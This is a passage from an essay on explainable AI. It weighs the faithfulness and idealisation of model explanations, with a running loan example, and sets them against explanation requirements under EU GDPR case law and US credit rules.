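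Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to people's habit of reading intentions into what they see. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants attributed emotions and aims to moving shapes. Readers of a highlight may similarly take it for a summary the model made before deciding, or for evidence it gathered afterwards. A select-predict model does not necessarily do either. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful interpretation aligned if the model also behaves the way readers think the interpretation implies.

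Predict-select-verify changes the order of the steps so that the selector can no longer influence the decision. The predictor first decides from the full text. The selector then picks some words, and a final check confirms that the predictor makes the same decision from those words alone. The model also keeps its accuracy, whereas the select-predict methods made 3 to 90 per cent more errors on SST-2 than similar models that read the full text.

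With this remedy, a reader can safely conclude that the highlighted words support the decision, but not that they produced it, because the actual cause may still be hidden. A predictor that read the whole review might respond to "Iran" and also classify the single word "disappointed" as negative, so "disappointed" would pass the check. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the highlight doesn't cover all the evidence, but a reader who doesn't know this will still be misled, so the lender has to tell them.

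### Which simplifications are acceptable

The other risk comes from leaving things out. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining a complicated model with a simpler stand-in, because a stand-in that works differently from the model misdescribes it. She recommends using simple models in the first place, and argues that for many purposes they are about as accurate. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection and reconstructs it as three premises:

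1. The stand-in computes a different function from the model.
2. It sometimes gives different outputs.
3. A stand-in with both defects probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two. If a simple stand-in matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. He rejects the third, because scientists gain understanding from models they know to be false.

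The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not attract one another. Physicists have a more accurate equation that accounts for this attraction. But within a well-understood range the attraction makes little difference, and students who learn the simple law understand gases better than before. Similarly, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share blood with neighbours that have failed to feed. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove complications that would otherwise hide the long-term benefit of returning favours.

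Fleisher finds three benefits in such falsehoods, which philosophers call idealisations. They make a model simple enough to follow. They show what makes no difference, as the ideal gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. They focus attention on one pattern by leaving out others, even ones that matter. He argues that LIME's weighted sums have the same benefits because they are easy to read, give unimportant inputs a weight of zero, and focus on small changes to the case being explained.

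The loan model shows how far this defence extends. A stand-in for Ben's case might be "the model approves anyone with a clean history or a listed postcode". It is correct for all four forms with an income, which cover every change Ben could make while keeping his. It is wrong about applicants who have only a clean history or only a listed postcode, so it matches the model on six of the eight forms. The clerk's rule about debts matched the model on every applicant at the branch, but following it would not have got Ben a loan. The number of matching outputs is therefore a poor guide to which falsehoods are harmless.

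An underground map is a better guide. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, points out that it distorts distances and the positions of tunnels, but must have the right lines, stations and connections to be of any use. Passengers want to know where to change trains, and the distortions don't affect the answer. Similarly, Fleisher's reply can justify a stand-in that gets the arithmetic wrong, omits inputs that make no difference within a stated range, or fails for applicants quite unlike Ben. It can't justify one that gives weight to an input the model never used, omits a cause the question is about, or wrongly predicts the effect of a change Ben is considering. A stand-in that left out the postcode might be enough for Ben if he can't move, but not for an investigator who wants to know whether the lender discriminates by area.

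Flagging a falsehood also requires a reader who recognises it. A competent physicist knows that molecules attract one another, so she understands that a value of zero for that attraction means "negligible here". Ben doesn't know how the lender's model treats income, so if he sees a weight of zero beside income, he may conclude that he can give up his job. The zero is a flag for him only if the lender adds that it applies as long as he keeps his income.

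Fleisher's claim is about what is possible in principle. He admits that methods such as LIME and SHAP often disagree about which inputs mattered most to a decision, and that adversarial attacks can defeat some of them, so successful uses may be rare at present. He also agrees with Rudin that there is a strong reason to use a simple model when it performs as well as a complex one.

### Grasping an explanation and using it

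Fleisher and Páez both think the purpose of an explanation is to produce understanding. For Fleisher, it is enough that a person accepts an explanation and can use the causal information in it. Páez puts more weight on grasping how a system's parts depend on one another.

Páez describes someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases cause global warming but has never thought about how. This person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why. He couldn't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a huge volcanic eruption, because answering such questions takes some knowledge of how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding one decision likewise requires at least a local grasp of the model that made it.

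He therefore thinks little of methods that only alter inputs and record outputs. In his view, they give a functional understanding, like knowing that an alarm clock beeps because its owner set it for seven, without knowing the circuit that sounds the buzzer. People who only change inputs must generalise from a few trials, and their conclusions may fail when the data change. He prefers stand-in models that represent how the whole system behaves and come with a clear statement of where they fail.

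This is right about large models, where nobody can try every input, and about cases like the two banks, where changing the applications would never reveal which check came first. It is too strict for the loan model, because eight trials show everything that model can do. Someone who has seen the results can answer any what-if question about a form, even without a theory of the network. How much of the mechanism a person must understand depends on what they need to do.

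Páez also argues that true causal explanations of opaque models' decisions are impossible, partly because training and evaluating them involve randomness. He concludes that understanding shouldn't require truth. But randomness in training doesn't prevent anyone from running the finished network again with one input changed to test whether "a clean history would have changed this decision" is true. The underground map shows that an account can be useful without being true in every detail, but it doesn't show that the details Ben relies on can be false.

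Treating understanding as a set of abilities has the advantage that researchers can test for them. Three abilities matter most to the people in these examples:

- **Predicting.** Ben should be able to say what the model would do if his history were clean. His sister, who wrongly assumed that the model refuses everyone without an income, could predict only the changes the engineer had mentioned.
- **Correcting.** An engineer who has to stop the model using postcodes needs to know where the postcode enters. A developer who sees a highlight wants to know whether the model looked at the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones.
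- **Contesting.** Ben needs to know which entries counted against him, so that he can check whether they are accurate and argue about whether they should count.

A person who has one of these abilities doesn't always have the others. In the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the participants who were best at predicting the model were worse at correcting its mistakes. A test of one ability is therefore weak evidence of another.

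Páez describes several experiments on which formats people understand best. In 2011, Huysmans and colleagues gave 51 graduate business students credit-scoring problems. The students answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or written rules. In a study by Allahyari and Lavesson the same year, 100 non-experts judged decision trees more understandable than lists of rules, but the study did not test how well they could use either format. Páez adds that none of the methods in a large 2018 review came with real experiments on how long people need to understand the stand-in model, although a loan officer may have only a few minutes.

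In 2026, Mayne and colleagues tested prediction on a much larger scale, but they used language models as the readers. A loan applicant may not be able to extract the same information from an explanation. Testing whether people can use an explanation to contest a decision would need a separate experiment. Researchers could plant mistakes in some applicants' records and count how many of those applicants find the mistake from the explanation they receive.

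### Can people understand what networks learn?

No format will help if the network's method is beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the principle of explanatory optimism as the assumption that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. They present it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true.

The successes so far offer it some support. Researchers have explained how a small network does modular arithmetic, and found a step that represents Texas when a model gets from Dallas to Austin. But these explanations rely on concepts people already had, a clock face and a state. Other cases may be harder. Fleisher thinks that even if researchers knew exactly which features of the world a network tracks and what each unit contributes, those features would probably be complex and look arbitrary to people. For example, a lender's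 network might respond to a mixture of forty spending habits that has no name and matches no concept a banker has.

The conjecture is also difficult to test. A failed search doesn't prove that no understandable account exists, and the published successes may come from the behaviours that are easiest to explain. People can learn new concepts, so a mixture that looks arbitrary now may one day have a familiar name. The name would help only if people learned to recognise the mixture in new cases and reason with it.

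Some explanations are possible even if the conjecture is false. The lender can run Ben's form again with a clean history and see that the decision changes, whether or not anyone understands the network's algorithm. But whether the bank rejected the woman with bad credit because of her gender depends on the intermediate steps, and if those steps had no description in human terms, she might never find out.

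### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives applicants like Ben a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court interpreted this right in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to datenrecht.ch, a site on data protection law, Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer her score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in it. An Austrian court found this insufficient. Such a statement can be true but uninformative. The loan model's three inputs also have equal weight, but Ben could know this without knowing which ones counted against him or how many he needed.

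The main requirement, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment, is that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Merely handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

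The court also rejects a detailed description of every step, as datenrecht.ch reports, and doesn't accept the complexity of the process as an excuse for giving no explanation. It sets these requirements because the information should allow the person to check that their data are correct and lawfully used, put their point of view and challenge the decision. In effect, the court judges an explanation by what it enables the person to do, mainly to contest the decision.

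A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The judgment rules out national laws that normally deny access when it would reveal such secrets.

The interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question. In March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit-scoring firms about the judgment. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a ruling that applied the judgment directly and required more detail than companies had usually given. A court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain the individual factors behind a customer's score of 85.96 per cent.

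PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports a later decision, from 11 June 2026, in which Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that general economic statistics do not become a customer's personal data just because a bureau uses them to calculate a score. The court left open whether the bureau must disclose them as part of the logic of the decision. If Ben's lender had compiled its list of postcodes from regional statistics, he could not demand those statistics as his own data, but he might still have a right to know how the list affected him. The European Commission has also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which privacy regulators oppose.

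### What the US credit rule requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the law's 1976 legislative history, which describes reasons that consumers would benefit from knowing, such as a short residence in the area, a recent change of job or overstretched finances.

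Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation B, lenders must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit, and those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone.

Two later CFPB circulars applied these requirements to artificial intelligence. Under the first, from 2022, lenders that use complex algorithms must still disclose the specific principal reasons for a refusal, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. In the second, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to pick inaccurate reasons from its sample checklist.

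The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the first withdrawal to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second circular among the withdrawn documents. The bureau did not withdraw Regulation B itself, and the official interpretation still contained the accuracy requirement in August 2026. Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in litigation, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025).

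### Five letters to Ben

The two sets of rules would treat different letters to Ben differently.

| Reason in the letter | True of the model? | What Ben can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Your existing debts | No | Pay them off and be refused again |
| All three inputs have equal weight | Yes | Very little |
| Your repayment history and your postcode | Yes | Check both entries for mistakes |
| A clean history or a listed postcode would have been enough | Yes | Check both entries and decide which to change |
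| We approve anyone with at least two of a steady income, a clean history and a listed postcode | Yes | Predict any decision and challenge the rule itself |

The letter about debts breaks the US rule, because the model doesn't consider debts. The letter that only names his history and postcode seems to meet it, since the lender needn't explain how those factors counted. The European court asks for more, and the letter about what would have been enough for approval is close to what the court suggested. For a model this small, the model's complete rule is also the best explanation, because it fits in a sentence. The court's objection to disclosing an algorithm applies to formulas that the applicant couldn't follow.

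Both sets of rules also depend on the lender knowing what its model did. If the second lender took its reasons from conditional Shapley scores, it would name the postcode, which its model never used, and the applicant could not detect the error from the letter.
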